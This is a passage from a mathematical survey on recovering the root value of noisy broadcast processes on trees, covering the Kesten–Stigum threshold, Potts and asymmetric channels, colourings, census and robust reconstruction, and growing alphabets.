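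This also explains why a majority vote does so well here. To leading order in τ, E[M²] equals d(dρ² − 1)/(d − 1), and the lower bound from the leaf sum has the same leading term. Close to the threshold, belief propagation therefore extracts almost no information beyond what the leaf sum contains. The recursion from the contraction proof gives an upper bound twice as large, so that bound is loose in this range.

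The distribution of L further above the threshold has no known closed form, but Yu and Polyanskiy (2022) proved in *Ising Model on Locally Tree-like Graphs* that it is unique. The recursion for L has at most one limiting distribution other than the constant zero, and converges to it from any starting point that contains some information about the leaves. Earlier proofs needed dρ² to exceed about 3.5. The new proof introduces a measure of distance between distributions that shrinks after a finite number of generations at every noise level.

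### Irregular trees

The contraction proof also works when nodes have different numbers of children. On any tree, E[M²] is at most the probability that the root stays connected to the leaves when each edge survives with probability ρ². By the definition of the branching number, this probability tends to 0 as the depth grows if the branching number times ρ² is less than 1, and then no method can recover the root. Since weighted majority succeeds when the product exceeds 1, the branching number replaces d in the threshold for every infinite tree.

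Evans and colleagues proved this before the shorter argument existed, by treating the tree as a network of pipes. A cut is a set of nodes that every path from the root to the leaves must cross. They showed that, for any cut, the mutual information between the root and the leaves is at most the sum of ρ²ᵏ over the cut's nodes, where k is each node's depth. If each edge in generation k is a pipe of capacity ρ²ᵏ, the smallest such sum equals the largest flow from the root to the leaves. The branching number can also be defined by flow, as the largest b for which pipes of capacity cᵏ in generation k can carry a nonzero flow to infinity whenever c exceeds 1/b.

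They prove the bound by comparing the tree with a "stringy" tree, in which the paths from the root to the nodes of the cut have the same lengths but share no edges. They construct a random rule that turns the values at the ends of these paths into values with the same distribution as those at the original cut. The stringy tree is therefore at least as informative about the root. The values at its path ends are independent given the root, so the total information is at most the sum over the paths, and a path of length k contributes at most ρ²ᵏ.

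This upper bound limits how much information can flow through the tree, and the electrical lower bound guarantees that a weighted vote achieves an advantage of at least 1/(1 + R).

An example is a tree whose generations alternate between four children per node and one, so that they contain 4, 4, 16, 16, 64, 64, … nodes. The population quadruples every two generations, so the branching number is 2 and the critical flip rate is 14.6%, as on the binary tree. Using the average number of children over generations, 2.5, would wrongly give a critical rate of 18.4%. At a flip rate of 17%, ρ² is 0.4356. After twenty generations the tree has 4¹⁰ leaves, just over a million, and the sum over the cut through all of them is 4¹⁰ × 0.4356²⁰ = 0.063. Every two further generations multiply this sum by 0.76, so the information about the root tends to zero.

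In this tree, all nodes in a generation have the same number of children, and the branching number equals the growth rate per generation. In trees where some branches are more crowded than others, the branching number can be smaller than the growth rate, because many of the leaves may descend from a few nodes in an earlier generation.

If the branching number times ρ² is exactly 1, whether the root is recoverable depends on finer details of the tree. *The critical Ising model on trees, concave recursions and nonlinear capacity* (Pemantle and Peres, 2010) shows that the root is then recoverable if and only if the resistance R stays bounded as the tree deepens. On the regular binary tree at the threshold, R is h/2, which grows without limit, so the root is not recoverable. Suppose instead that generation k has about k²·2ᵏ nodes, spread evenly over the branches. The branching number is still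 2, but generation k contributes only about 1/k² to the resistance. These contributions have a finite sum, so the root is recoverable even at ρ² = ½.

### Extremality in the Ising model

Physicists call the broadcast process on an infinite tree the free-boundary state of the Ising model, because it is the limit of finite magnets whose outermost spins have no outside constraint. The correlation ρ equals tanh β, where β is the inverse temperature, so by the threshold theorem this state is extremal on the d-ary tree exactly when d tanh²β ≤ 1.

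The state is extremal exactly when reconstruction is impossible, meaning that distant spins carry no information about the root. If spins keep some information about the root however far away they are, the state can be split according to their values, for example by whether the normalised leaf sum converges to a positive or a negative number. Each part obeys the same local rule as the whole, so the original state is a mixture and therefore not extremal. Conversely, Evans and colleagues show that if distant spins lose all information about the root, they also lose it about any finite group of nodes. No event in the far distance can then split the state, so it is extremal.

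On the binary tree, the free-boundary state is extremal at temperatures (1/β) of 1.13 and above. The transition for all-plus leaves occurs at dρ = 1, which is a temperature of 1.82. Below that temperature, more than one state satisfies the local rule. Between 1.13 and 1.82, the free-boundary state is therefore one of several possible states but is not a mixture of others.

Pavel Bleher, Jean Ruiz and Valentin Zagrebnov proved extremality on regular trees in 1995, including at the threshold. They adapted recursive methods that Chayes, Chayes, Sethna and Thouless developed in 1986 for a magnet whose outermost spins are independent coin tosses, a different problem with the same critical temperature. Dmitry Ioffe published a shorter proof for regular trees in 1996, and later one for general trees after hearing a lecture on the work of Evans and colleagues. According to Evans and colleagues, an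 inequality in Evans's 1994 thesis on unreliable computer circuits already implied the result everywhere except at the threshold, but nobody noticed the connection at the time.

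## Larger alphabets, where the root can be recovered below the threshold

For two-valued symmetric signals, the leaf sum and the best possible method fail at the same noise level. For general channels, dλ² > 1 is still sufficient for recovery but not always necessary.

### What carries over from two values

The leaf sum extends to a general channel if each value i gets a score v(i), chosen so that a child's average score is λ times its parent's score. Such scores exist because λ is an eigenvalue of the transition matrix. For the Potts channel, any scores that add up to zero work, such as +1 for red, −1 for blue and 0 for every other color. If the root has value i, the leaves' total score averages (dλ)ʰv(i). The variance calculation for the leaf sum carries over with λ in place of ρ, so the scatter grows no faster than the mean when dλ² > 1. Two root values with different scores therefore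 remain distinguishable at every depth.

No method can recover the root of a Potts channel when d|λ| ≤ 1. The proof in Mossel's survey runs the process from two different root values and matches the random choices of the two runs as closely as possible. Once the runs agree at a node, they can agree on everything below it. Where they disagree, each child disagrees with probability |λ|. The disagreements form a branching process with an average of d|λ| successors per node. This process dies out, so the leaves of a deep tree are the same for both roots.

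This leaves the range of |λ| between 1/d and 1/√d. Giving the observer extra information makes it possible to rule out recovery in part of this range. Suppose the observer only has to decide whether the root is red or blue, and also learns the position of every node of any other colour. The red and blue nodes then form a two-valued symmetric process on a randomly thinned tree, so the theorem for irregular trees applies. Recovery is therefore impossible when qdλ²/(2 + (q − 2)λ) ≤ 1. For three colours on the binary tree, this covers positive λ up to 2/3, compared with the Kesten–Stigum threshold of 0.707.

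### Agreement between branches

Mossel (2001), in *Reconstruction on Trees*, proved that the root can be recovered in part of this range. Wenjian Liu's notes *Reconstruction on Trees* (2010) give the exact statement for Potts channels. For any d and positive λ with dλ > 1, there is a number Q such that the root is recoverable for every alphabet with more than Q values.

The root can be recovered below the threshold because agreement between siblings is stronger evidence of their parent's value in a large alphabet. On the binary tree with λ = 0.6, dλ² = 0.72 and dλ = 1.2. If a node's two children have the same value, the node shares it with probability 94% when there are two possible values and 99.96% when there are 1,000. Two fresh draws from 1,000 values rarely coincide, so a match almost always means that both children copied their parent.

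The same reasoning works over longer distances. A value drawn afresh at a node can spread only to that node's descendants. Coincidences aside, a value that appears in both halves of the tree must therefore have come from the root. Lee (2026), in *Robust Reconstruction on Trees with a Growing Alphabet*, calls such a pair of matching leaves "two witnesses". The leaf totals don't contain this evidence, because a value that first appeared lower down can have as many copies as the root's value. Only the positions distinguish them, since the copies of the later value all lie in one branch.

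Lee studies the limiting case in which fresh draws never coincide. In the example with λ = 0.6, chains of copying from the root reach arbitrarily deep leaves through a given child with probability 0.6 × 5/9 = 1/3, and through both children with probability 1/9. If they do so through both children, the observer can identify the root with certainty. With probability 4/9, every chain dies out and the leaves carry no information about the root. The best method is therefore right between 11% and 56% of the time, whereas a blind guess from an unlimited alphabet is never right.

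With a finite alphabet, coincidences are unavoidable in a deep tree because the leaves far outnumber the values. Mossel's proof therefore applies the matching argument repeatedly, over blocks of l generations. If dλ > 1, then for any number b there is an l such that, with a probability that does not depend on b, the root heads a skeleton of faithful copies in which every member has at least b copies l generations below it. The observer looks for a skeleton of this shape whose leaves all share one value. If the root has a different value, such a match can arise only through coincidences. The chance of a coincidence within one block depends on l and q but not on the depth of the tree, so a large enough q keeps these errors rare however deep the tree is.

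### Channels whose second eigenvalue is zero

Mossel also found channels with λ = 0 that allow recovery, even though dλ² is then zero for every d. His survey describes a family of them, and its simplest useful member has three values:

- A node with value 0 gives each child the value 0 with probability ½, and 1 or 2 with probability ¼ each.
- A node with value 1 gives every child the value 0.
- A node with value 2 gives each child the value 1 or 2 with probability ½ each.

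Whatever the value of a node, each of its grandchildren is 0 with probability ½ and 1 or 2 with probability ¼ each. A single grandchild is therefore independent of its grandparent, and the second eigenvalue is zero. But a node's value can be inferred from the values of its children if there are many of them. If all the children are 0, the parent is almost certainly 1. If none are 0, the parent is almost certainly 2, and if about half are 0, the parent is 0.

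An observer can work upwards in this way, assigning each parent a value according to whether the fraction of its children labelled 0 is below ¼, between ¼ and ¾, or above ¾. Suppose each node has 50 children, and each child's label is wrong with probability at most 1%. By Hoeffding's inequality, which bounds how far an average of independent terms strays from its mean, the parent's label is then wrong with probability below 0.7%. The errors therefore do not build up, and the observer identifies the root with more than 99% accuracy at any depth. Mossel used the same idea to prove more generally that, if no two values give their children the same distribution, the root is recoverable once d is large enough.

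Mossel and Peres (2003), in *Information Flow on Trees*, constructed a more extreme case. For any b, they found a channel for which the root of the b-ary tree is independent of the entire second generation, yet trees with enough children per node retain information about the root. The construction borrows from secret sharing, a cryptographic technique that splits a secret into pieces that are useless until enough of them are combined. Each value is a polynomial of degree at most b over a finite field. A child evaluates its parent's polynomial at one of b + 1 fixed nonzero points, chosen at random, and stores the result as the constant term of an otherwise random polynomial. Any b grandchildren of the root with the same parent reveal at most b points of that parent's polynomial, which give no information about its constant term, the only part that depends on the root. More than b siblings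 can reveal the whole polynomial.

### Why the behaviour changes at four values

For Potts channels, Sly (2008), in *Reconstruction of Symmetric Potts Models*, found how the answer depends on q. Suppose the observer draws a guess at random from the root's posterior distribution, and let xₕ be the probability that this guess is right on a tree of depth h, minus 1/q. The root is unrecoverable exactly when xₕ tends to zero. For small xₕ, Sly proved that

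xₕ₊₁ ≈ dλ²xₕ + [d(d − 1)/2] · [q(q − 4)/(q − 1)] · λ⁴xₕ².

For q = 2, xₕ is half of E[M²], and the formula reproduces the behaviour of E[M²] near the threshold.

The factor q − 4 comes from combining pairs of branches. Suppose two branches multiply the weight of value i by 1 + uᵢ and 1 + wᵢ, where uᵢ and wᵢ are small. Together they multiply it by 1 + uᵢ + wᵢ + uᵢwᵢ. With two symmetric values, the product uᵢwᵢ is the same for both, so it cancels when the observer rescales the weights to sum to 1. With more values, it does not cancel and adds weight to values that both branches make more likely. On average, this gives a gain proportional to q − 2. The overlap between what the two branches reveal causes a loss of 2 on the same scale, which leaves q − 4.

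For q ≥ 5 the quadratic term is positive. Slightly below the threshold, the linear term reduces x by a small fraction each generation, but the quadratic term more than offsets this loss once x exceeds a small critical level. An observer who sees the leaves without error starts far above that level, and Sly proved that x then never decays to zero. The Kesten–Stigum threshold is therefore not exact for q ≥ 5, for any d and either sign of λ.

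This also makes the information about the root vanish abruptly as the noise increases, because x cannot converge to a value between zero and the critical level. Mézard and Montanari observed this in 2006, when they located the thresholds numerically by passing large random samples of posterior distributions up the tree. The table gives their results for the binary tree and positive λ, with noise levels converted to dλ².

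| Values q | Critical dλ² | Information about the root at the transition | Value of x at the transition |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.998 | 0.05 bits | 0.015 |
| 7 | 0.989 | 0.14 bits | 0.028 |
| 10 | 0.975 | 0.23 bits | 0.040 |
| 15 | 0.956 | 0.37 bits | 0.053 |

For moderate alphabets, the root can be recovered only slightly below the threshold. On the binary tree, Mossel's limit dλ = 1 corresponds to dλ² = 0.5, and the critical value of dλ² is still well above 0.5 for an alphabet of 15 values. The range below the threshold where recovery is possible widens with the number of children d. For q = 5, the numerical critical value of dλ² falls from 0.998 at d = 2 to 0.980 at d = 15. Sly showed that for each q ≥ 5 the critical value tends to a constant below 1 as d grows.

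For q = 3 the quadratic term is negative, so at and below the threshold x tends to zero if it becomes small. When d is large, each child has only a weak influence, and the central limit theorem gives xₕ₊₁ ≈ g(dλ²xₕ) for an explicit function g. Sly proved that g(s) < s for q = 3, so x decreases until it is small enough for the quadratic argument to apply. The threshold is therefore exact for three values and either sign of λ, provided that d is large enough. The approximation behind g is not accurate enough for small d, so the proof does not cover the binary tree, for example.

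### The case of four values

With four values the quadratic term vanishes, so the outcome depends on smaller terms. Mézard and Montanari predicted that the threshold is exact for positive λ but not for negative λ, at least when d is not too large. Abbe and Sandon later conjectured that for negative λ it is inexact at every d, while Ricci-Tersenghi, Semerjian and Zdeborová conjectured that it is inexact only up to a critical d.

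Mossel and colleagues proved in 2022 that the threshold is exact for four values, with either sign of λ, once d is large enough. This rules out Abbe and Sandon's conjecture for trees. They also proved that for negative λ the threshold is not exact when d is below a critical value, for which they give a formula. On regular trees, the condition for failure reduces to

7d − 36√d + 7 < 0,

which holds up to d ≈ 24.4. If the number of children is random with a Poisson distribution, the critical average is about 22.3, as Ricci-Tersenghi and colleagues had predicted. With four values λ cannot be lower than −1/3, so a negative λ can reach dλ² = 1 only if d is at least 9. On regular trees, the threshold therefore lies within the channel's range but fails to be exact for d from 9 to 24.

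Mézard and Montanari's numbers fit this result. For four values and negative λ, their critical dλ² rises from 0.93 at d = 9 to 0.994 at d = 15 and 0.999 at d = 18, so the gap below 1 is already closing. They tested no larger d in this case, which explains why their prediction fails for large d.

The proofs establish exactness only for sufficiently large d, without specifying how large. The conjecture that the threshold is exact at every d for q = 3, and for q = 4 with positive λ, remains open for small d. For q = 4 with negative λ, the values of d above 24 but below the unspecified bound in the theorem are also open. Neither Lee (September 2026) nor *Slow Beats Fast at the Kesten-Stigum Threshold* (October 2026) reports any progress beyond large d.

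### Two values without symmetry

A two-valued channel is asymmetric if one value is more likely to flip than the other. Let π₁ and π₂ be the long-run frequencies of the two values along a chain of successive copies. The theorem of Borgs and colleagues for nearly symmetric channels holds for every d ≥ 2, but it does not specify how small the asymmetry must be.

Liu and Ning (2018), in *Large Degree Asymptotics and the Reconstruction Threshold of the Asymmetric Binary Channels*, found when the threshold is exact for large d. Their recursion has the same form as Sly's, but its quadratic term has the sign of 1 − 6π₁π₂. The threshold is exact for large enough d if π₁π₂ > 1/6, and is not exact for any d if π₁π₂ < 1/6. The product equals 1/6 when the rarer value has a frequency of about 21.1%.

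Strong asymmetry helps because the rarer value at a leaf is good evidence about the root. In the extreme case, nodes with the common value never produce the rare one, so a single rare leaf proves that all its ancestors, including the root, had the rare value. A rare root then remains detectable whenever its chains of copying survive, which requires only dλ > 1. Mossel's 2001 theorem shows that for any λ with dλ > 1, the root is still recoverable if the common value turns into the rare one with a small enough probability.

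In the hardcore model, a standard model of particles that repel each other, each node is either occupied or vacant, and the asymmetry comes from the rule that no two neighbours can both be occupied. The children of an occupied node are all vacant, while a child of a vacant node is occupied with some fixed probability. If a leaf is occupied, its parent must therefore be vacant. *Reconstruction threshold for the hardcore model* (Bhatnagar, Sly and Tetali, 2018) bounds the point where recovery begins. Near that point, dλ² is about (ln d)²/d, which tends to zero as d grows, so for large d the root can be recovered far below the Kesten–Stigum threshold of dλ² = 1.

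The table below lists the proved cases for regular trees. For negative λ, it includes only values of d for which the channel can reach the threshold.

| Channel | Threshold exact | Threshold not exact | Unsettled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two values, symmetric | Every d | | |
| Two values, π₁π₂ > 1/6 | Large d; every d if nearly symmetric | | Other small d |
| Two values, π₁π₂ < 1/6 | | Every d | |
| Potts, q = 3 | Large d | | Small d |
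| Potts, q = 4, λ > 0 | Large d | | Small d |
| Potts, q = 4, λ < 0 | Large d | d from 9 to 24 | Intermediate d |
| Potts, q ≥ 5 | | Every d | |

### Proper colourings and freezing

The gap is especially wide for random proper colourings, where each child takes a uniformly random colour other than its parent's. Here λ = −1/(q − 1), so q fixes the noise level, and the Kesten–Stigum threshold is at d = (q − 1)² children per vertex.

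Recovery begins much earlier because the leaves can determine the root's colour. A node is frozen if the colours of the leaves below it allow only one colour for that node. This happens exactly when each of the other q − 1 colours appears on at least one frozen child. A child that is not frozen has at least two possible colours, so it cannot rule out any colour for its parent.

How many children this takes is a version of the coupon collector's problem, which asks how many random draws are needed to see every item in a set. Collecting about q different colours takes roughly q log q draws (logarithms here are natural), and slightly more are needed because some children are not frozen. As Sly recounts, this argument proves recovery for

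d ≥ q(log q + log log q + 1 + o(1)),

where o(1) stands for a term that vanishes as q grows. In a separate paper on colourings, Sly proved that recovery is impossible for d ≤ q(log q + log log q + 1 − log 2 + o(1)). The two bounds differ by only about 0.69q.

With 100 colours, the Kesten–Stigum threshold is 9,801 children per node. Without the vanishing terms, the two bounds are about 713 and 644. At 713 children, dλ² is only 0.07.

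The frozen fraction can also be computed directly. If each child is frozen with probability p, its parent is frozen with probability approximately (1 − e^(−dp/(q−1)))^(q−1). The leaves are known, so the iteration starts at p = 1. For q = 100, p tends to zero when d is below about 750, and at that point the limit jumps to about 86%. Since 750 is somewhat above 713, the vanishing terms still matter at 100 colours.

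For small q, Mézard and Montanari determined numerically how many children are needed.

| Colours q | Kesten–Stigum threshold (q − 1)² | Smallest d with recovery |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4 | 5 |
| 4 | 9 | 8 |
| 5 | 16 | 13 |
| 6 | 25 | 17 |

They also proved that recovery is possible at 5, 9, 13 and 17 children respectively. The numerical result for four colours and eight children shows that freezing is sufficient for recovery but not necessary. In that tree, the frozen probability follows

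p → 1 − 3(1 − p/3)⁸ + 3(1 − 2p/3)⁸ − (1 − p)⁸,

which tends to zero from p = 1. Deep leaves therefore almost never force the root's colour, but they still make some colours more likely than others. With nine children, the frozen probability settles at roughly 85%.

*Reconstruction/Non-reconstruction Thresholds for Colourings of General Galton-Watson Trees* (Efthymiou, 2015) extends the leading-order result to random trees, in which each node draws its number of children independently from the same distribution. If that number is rarely far from its average d, the transition occurs at about d/ln d colours. The proof of recovery applies the freezing argument to a regular subtree of the random tree with nearly d children per node.

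When the root is not recoverable, the influence of the leaves fades quickly. *Sampling colourings of G(n,d/n) down to non-reconstruction* (2026) cites a result of Sly and Zhang for colourings strictly below the Kesten–Stigum threshold. For some constant ξ > 0 and all large depths h, the root's posterior distribution differs from uniform by more than e^(−ξh) with probability at most exp(−e^(ξh)). The 2026 paper derives related bounds for trees with a Poisson number of children to sample colourings of random networks.

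### Values passed to groups of children

In Gu's two-valued hypertree model, siblings receive their values in groups. Each node has a random number of groups, with an average of d, and each group contains g children. For positive λ, a whole group copies the parent's value with probability λ, and otherwise each child in the group independently takes either value with probability 1/2. The Kesten–Stigum threshold is then gdλ² = 1.

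In June 2026, Gu proved that the threshold is exact for groups of two or three children at every λ, including the negative values that make a unanimous copy less likely than under fair coin tosses. For groups of four, the threshold is exact when λ ≥ −1/18 (the lowest possible λ is −1/15), and for groups of five, it is exact when λ ≥ 1/46. The best earlier bounds were 1/7 for groups of four and 11/75 for groups of five. For both sizes, the threshold is known to fail when λ is sufficiently negative. For groups of six or more, it fails at weak correlations but is exact when λ ≥ 1/5.

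Sly's approach needs large d to show that the information about the root eventually becomes small, which is also why Potts channels with few children remain unsettled. Gu replaces this step with a computer calculation that works for any d. Like the earlier calculation for binary trees near the threshold, it produces rigorous bounds. For groups of three or four children, the calculation has to show that the information, measured by E[M²], falls below 0.2. A separate argument then shows that it tends to zero.

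A computer can check only finitely many noise levels, but the theorem covers a continuous range. Gu therefore runs the calculation slightly above the threshold, where the information does not vanish but can still fall below the required level. More noise or fewer groups can only reduce the information further, so each calculation covers an interval of cases. Gu leaves the extension to Potts channels for future work.

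## Counting leaves and reading noisy leaves

For many channels, an observer who sees every leaf exactly can recover the root even below the Kesten–Stigum threshold. But the threshold is exact for every fixed channel if the observer sees only the census (the number of leaves with each value), or knows each leaf's position but sees its value through heavy noise. Both results assume that repeated copying can turn any value into any other, and that the influence of the starting value dies out as copying continues.

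### The slowest-fading imbalance

Mossel and Peres proved that on a regular tree the census keeps information about the root when d|λ|² > 1 and loses all of it in the limit when d|λ|² < 1. The first claim can be proved by giving each leaf in state i the score v(i) from the second eigenvector, because the leaves' total score depends only on the census.

The second eigenvector matters because its signal lasts longest. Once its long-run average is subtracted, any other scoring of the values can typically be written as a sum of eigenvector parts, each of which shrinks by a factor of its eigenvalue from parent to child. If the part for λ is too weak to stand out from the scatter, so are the others.

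The scores may distinguish some root values but not others. For example, suppose there are four values, grouped into two pairs. A child keeps its parent's value with probability 0.6, switches to the other member of the pair with probability 0.3, and takes each value of the other pair with probability 0.05. Scoring one pair +1 and the other −1 gives the eigenvalue λ = 0.8, so dλ² = 1.28 on the binary tree. Scoring the two members of a pair +1 and −1 gives λ = 0.3 and dλ² = 0.18. The census therefore keeps information about which pair the root belongs to. A further theorem of Mossel and Peres implies that no method can tell the two members of a pair apart on deep trees, even with the leaves' positions.

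If λ is complex, the favoured value changes from one generation to the next. For example, if 1 tends to turn into 2, 2 into 3 and 3 into 1, the census favours a different value at each depth, but an observer who knows the depth can undo the rotation. Only the absolute value |λ| affects how fast the signal fades.

### Why the counts forget the root

Below the threshold, Kesten and Stigum's central limit theorem describes the census. If we subtract from each count its long-run share of the N leaves and divide by √N, the rescaled counts approach a joint normal distribution that is the same for every root value.

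To see why, we can cut the tree m generations above the leaves. In a deep tree, the values at the cut occur in nearly their long-run proportions, whatever the root was. Given these values, the subtrees below the cut are independent, so their combined fluctuations are approximately normal, with a variance that depends only on the proportions and on m. Generations above the cut contribute a share of the total variance that shrinks like (d|λ|²)ᵐ, which is about 0.14% when d|λ|² = 0.72 and m = 20. The root's effect on the average counts grows at most like (d|λ|)ʰ, up to a power of h, so it is negligible compared with √N.

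For three colours on the binary tree with λ = 0.6, the number of red leaves minus the number of blue leaves after twenty generations averages +38 for a red root and −38 for a blue one. The difference has a standard deviation of about 1,260.

Mossel points out that this does not prove the theorem. For instance, the number of red leaves might be an even number more often for one root value than for another. Dividing by √N hides such a pattern, but an observer with the exact counts could use it.

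Mossel and Peres rule this out by generating two trees together, with different root values. The central limit theorem lets them match the random choices so that, at some late generation, the two censuses differ by only a small fraction of √N. They then grow both trees for a fixed number of further generations. Each node adds a random list of counts, so the new census is a sum of many independent terms. A local central limit theorem, which gives the probabilities of individual totals, shows that neighbouring totals are almost equally likely. The small difference between the trees therefore hardly affects the distribution of the final census, and the two censuses can be made identical with probability close to 1.

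Channels with forbidden transitions need an extra step. In a proper colouring, a red root has no red children, so the census of the first generation gives some information about the root. Mossel and Peres show that, after a fixed number of generations, the same censuses are possible from every root value.

They conjecture that the census still fails exactly at the threshold, and they prove it for Potts channels and for all two-valued channels. Their proof for three colours compares a tree with a red root and a tree with a blue root. The trees have the third colour in the same positions and swap red and blue everywhere else, so the red count minus the blue count in one tree is the negative of that difference in the other. This difference changes sign repeatedly as the trees deepen. Near each sign change, the two censuses can be made equal with at least some fixed positive probability, and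 if an attempt fails, it can be repeated at a later sign change. Once the censuses agree, they can be kept equal in every later generation, because the current census determines the distribution of the next.

### Leaves seen through noise

Now suppose the observer knows the leaves' positions, but each leaf keeps its value only with probability p and otherwise shows an independent random draw. Robust reconstruction means recovery remains possible for every p > 0. Janson and Mossel (2004), in *Robust reconstruction on trees is determined by the second eigenvalue*, proved that it is possible when d|λ|² > 1 and impossible when d|λ|² < 1. This settled a conjecture of Mossel and Peres. On irregular trees with a bounded number of children, the branching number replaces d.

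The theorem also covers leaves that pass through extra steps of the channel before the observer sees them, and leaves that are erased. For erasures, the proof of impossibility requires every value to be able to turn into every other in one step.

Above the threshold, the census still works when the leaves are noisy. For symmetric two-valued signals, if the noise replaces some leaves with fair coin tosses, it multiplies the mean of the leaf sum by p and the correlation between two different leaves by p². Each leaf's own variance stays the same, but above the threshold these variances make up a negligible share of the sum's variance in deep trees. The ratio of the squared mean to the variance, which is a lower bound on the advantage, therefore has the same limit as without noise.

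If coin tosses replace 99% of the leaves on the binary tree with ρ = 0.8, the lower bound is only 0.014 after twenty generations, but it rises to 0.36 after forty and 0.437 after sixty. The noise delays convergence, but the limit is still 0.4375, as for exact leaves.

### Why only λ matters for weak messages

Heavy noise weakens the messages in belief propagation, which simplifies the recursion. Suppose the leaves below a child multiply the weight of each possible child value j by 1 + uⱼ, where all the uⱼ are small. They then multiply the weight of each parent value i by 1 plus the average of uⱼ over the child's possible values, given that the parent has value i, so the edge applies the transition matrix to the list u.

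Where two branches meet, their messages aᵢ and bᵢ combine to aᵢ + bᵢ + aᵢbᵢ. If the messages are around 0.01, the product aᵢbᵢ is only around 0.0001, so to a good approximation, belief propagation applies the transition matrix to each child's message and adds the results.

The messages can be positive or negative, so their mean square is a natural measure of their strength. In the long run, each edge multiplies the mean square by at most about |λ|², and adding d nearly independent messages multiplies it by d. Siblings' messages are correlated through their parent, but when the messages are weak, the effect of this correlation is negligible, as are the products. The mean square therefore changes by a factor of about d|λ|² per generation, regardless of the channel's other details.

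Janson and Mossel turn this into a proof using a quantity they call the discrepancy, which measures how much the distribution of the observed leaves varies with the root value. They choose a measure of vector length under which every step shrinks vectors by a factor barely above |λ|. The usual measure would not work for every channel, because a transition matrix can stretch some vectors for a few steps before they start to shrink. With their measure, an edge multiplies the discrepancy by barely more than |λ|². Joining d branches multiplies it by at most d(1 + δ), where δ is as small as desired if the discrepancy starts small enough.

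Below the threshold, we can choose δ so that the combined factor is less than 1. If the noise is heavy enough that the discrepancy starts in this range, the discrepancy shrinks in every generation and tends to zero. The total variation distance between the leaf distributions for any two root values is at most a constant times the square root of the discrepancy, so it also tends to zero.

The argument does not cover d|λ|² = 1, where the linear part neither grows nor shrinks and the outcome depends on the neglected products. Sly's expansion for Potts channels suggests that the outcome depends on the size of the alphabet, since its quadratic term makes weak information grow for five or more values and shrink for two or three.

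### Mild noise and heavy noise

Below the threshold, enough noise in the leaves destroys the information about the root, but a smaller amount may not. For the three-valued channel with λ = 0 and 50 children per node, the level-by-level method still finds the root with more than 99% accuracy when 1% of the leaves are wrong. Since dλ² = 0, Janson and Mossel's theorem guarantees that heavy enough noise makes the same root unrecoverable.

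Ricci-Tersenghi, Semerjian and Zdeborová (2018), in *Typology of phase transitions in Bayesian inference problems*, explain this through the fixed points of belief propagation. One fixed point, which always exists, carries no information about the root. Below the threshold it is stable, so sufficiently weak messages fade. If noiseless leaves still give information about the root below the threshold, there is also a second, informative fixed point. Belief propagation reaches this second point when the leaves are mildly noisy, but heavy noise weakens the messages so much that they converge to the uninformative one.

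For Potts channels with five or more values, Sly's expansion gives a rough estimate of the boundary. With ten values on the binary tree and dλ² = 0.99, the excess x of the success probability over 1/q must start above about 0.006 to avoid decaying to zero. If a fraction p of the leaves is visible and the rest are erased, x starts at 0.9p, so recovery should remain possible if more than roughly 0.7% of the leaves are visible. This fraction tends to zero as dλ² approaches 1 from below.

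The same distinction appears when the observer also receives a weak hint about every node in the tree. For two-valued symmetric signals, Yu and Polyanskiy proved that the leaves add no information in the limit, for any d and ρ, however weak the hints are. This fails for larger alphabets. *Uniqueness of BP fixed point for the Potts model and applications* (Gu and Polyanskiy, 2023) shows that if exact leaves reveal the root of a Potts channel below the threshold, they still add information when the hints are weak enough. Belief propagation stays near the uninformative state when it uses only the hints, but reaches the informative state when it also uses the exact leaves.

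Above the threshold, a separate question is whether noisy leaves eventually give the same accuracy as exact ones. Mossel, Neeman and Sly (2016), in *Belief propagation, robust reconstruction and optimal recovery of block models*, proved that they do for two-valued symmetric signals when dρ² exceeds some constant, and Yu and Polyanskiy's uniqueness theorem extends this to every dρ² > 1. For Potts channels, Gu and Polyanskiy prove it for symmetric noise when

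dλ² > 1 + C · max(λ, 1/q) · log q,

where C is a constant that does not depend on the channel. It is not true of every model. In some models where values pass to groups of children, Ricci-Tersenghi and colleagues found a range above the threshold in which very noisy leaves lead to a less accurate informative state than exact leaves do.

### Alphabets that grow with the tree

In September 2026, Lee proved that noisy recovery has a different threshold, dλ = 1, when the number of values q grows with the depth. The theorem concerns Potts channels with fixed positive λ on random trees with an average of d children per node. Let r be the smallest probability that a noisy leaf shows its true value, and w the largest probability that it shows any particular wrong value. Both may change with q, and r may tend to zero.

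When dλ > 1, noisy and exact leaves lead to the same posterior distribution of the root in the limit, under three assumptions:

- The number of children has finite moments of every order, which holds for regular trees and for Poisson numbers of children.
- The depth h grows fast enough for r(dλ)ʰ to tend to infinity.
- For some δ > 0, w becomes negligible compared with r^(ζ+δ), where ζ = ln d/ln(dλ).

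A second version of the theorem needs fewer moments but sets a stricter limit on w.

The exponent ζ comes from counting true and false copies. A node has on average (dλ)ᵍ faithful copies g generations below it, and at least a fraction r of them remain visible. For about one to be visible, (dλ)ᵍ must be about 1/r, so the generation contains dᵍ = r^(−ζ) nodes. Among these, noise produces any particular wrong value at most about w·r^(−ζ) times. The third assumption keeps this number small.

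Suppose a leaf shows its true value with probability q^(−θ) and errors are spread evenly over the other values. The assumptions then require θ < 1/ζ, which is 0.263 on the binary tree with λ = 0.6. With θ = 0.2 and a million values, only 6.3% of the leaves show their true value. The depth must then be well above 15 generations, and the theorem applies as q and the depth increase further. The limiting accuracy is the same as for exact leaves and an unlimited alphabet, between 11% and 56%.

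Lee's proof starts from the fact that two matching leaves in different branches below a node identify its value. The nodes near the root that are identified this way contain almost all the information about the root. If the root's value reaches the leaves, these nodes can fail to reveal it only if all its chains of copying share their first m edges, which in this example has probability at most 0.8ᵐ. Noise rarely removes every copy of a value that has spread far enough. Correct leaves become rare as r tends to zero, and Lee compensates by first combining the lowest generations and requiring several matching leaves in each of two branches.

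If dλ ≤ 1, the chains of copying die out, and even exact leaves carry no information about the root in the limit.

Here dλ² is 0.72, yet the result is compatible with Janson and Mossel's theorem, which applies to a fixed alphabet when the noise is heavy enough to make every message weak. The amount of noise required may depend on the alphabet. In Lee's setting, the messages need not be weak even when most leaves are wrong. In the example with a million values, a leaf is about 67,000 times as likely to show a given value when that value is correct as when another one is, so two matching leaves are still strong evidence of a common origin. For any fixed alphabet, enough noise removes this advantage, but Lee's theorem implies that the amount needed increases with q.

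The table compares the conditions for recovery, with the first three rows referring to a fixed channel on a regular tree.

| Task | Condition | Exact? |
|---|---|---|
| Recovery from the census | d\|λ\|² > 1 | Yes, though failure at equality is proved only for Potts and two-valued channels |
| Recovery under arbitrarily heavy leaf noise | d\|λ\|² > 1 | Yes, with equality open in general |
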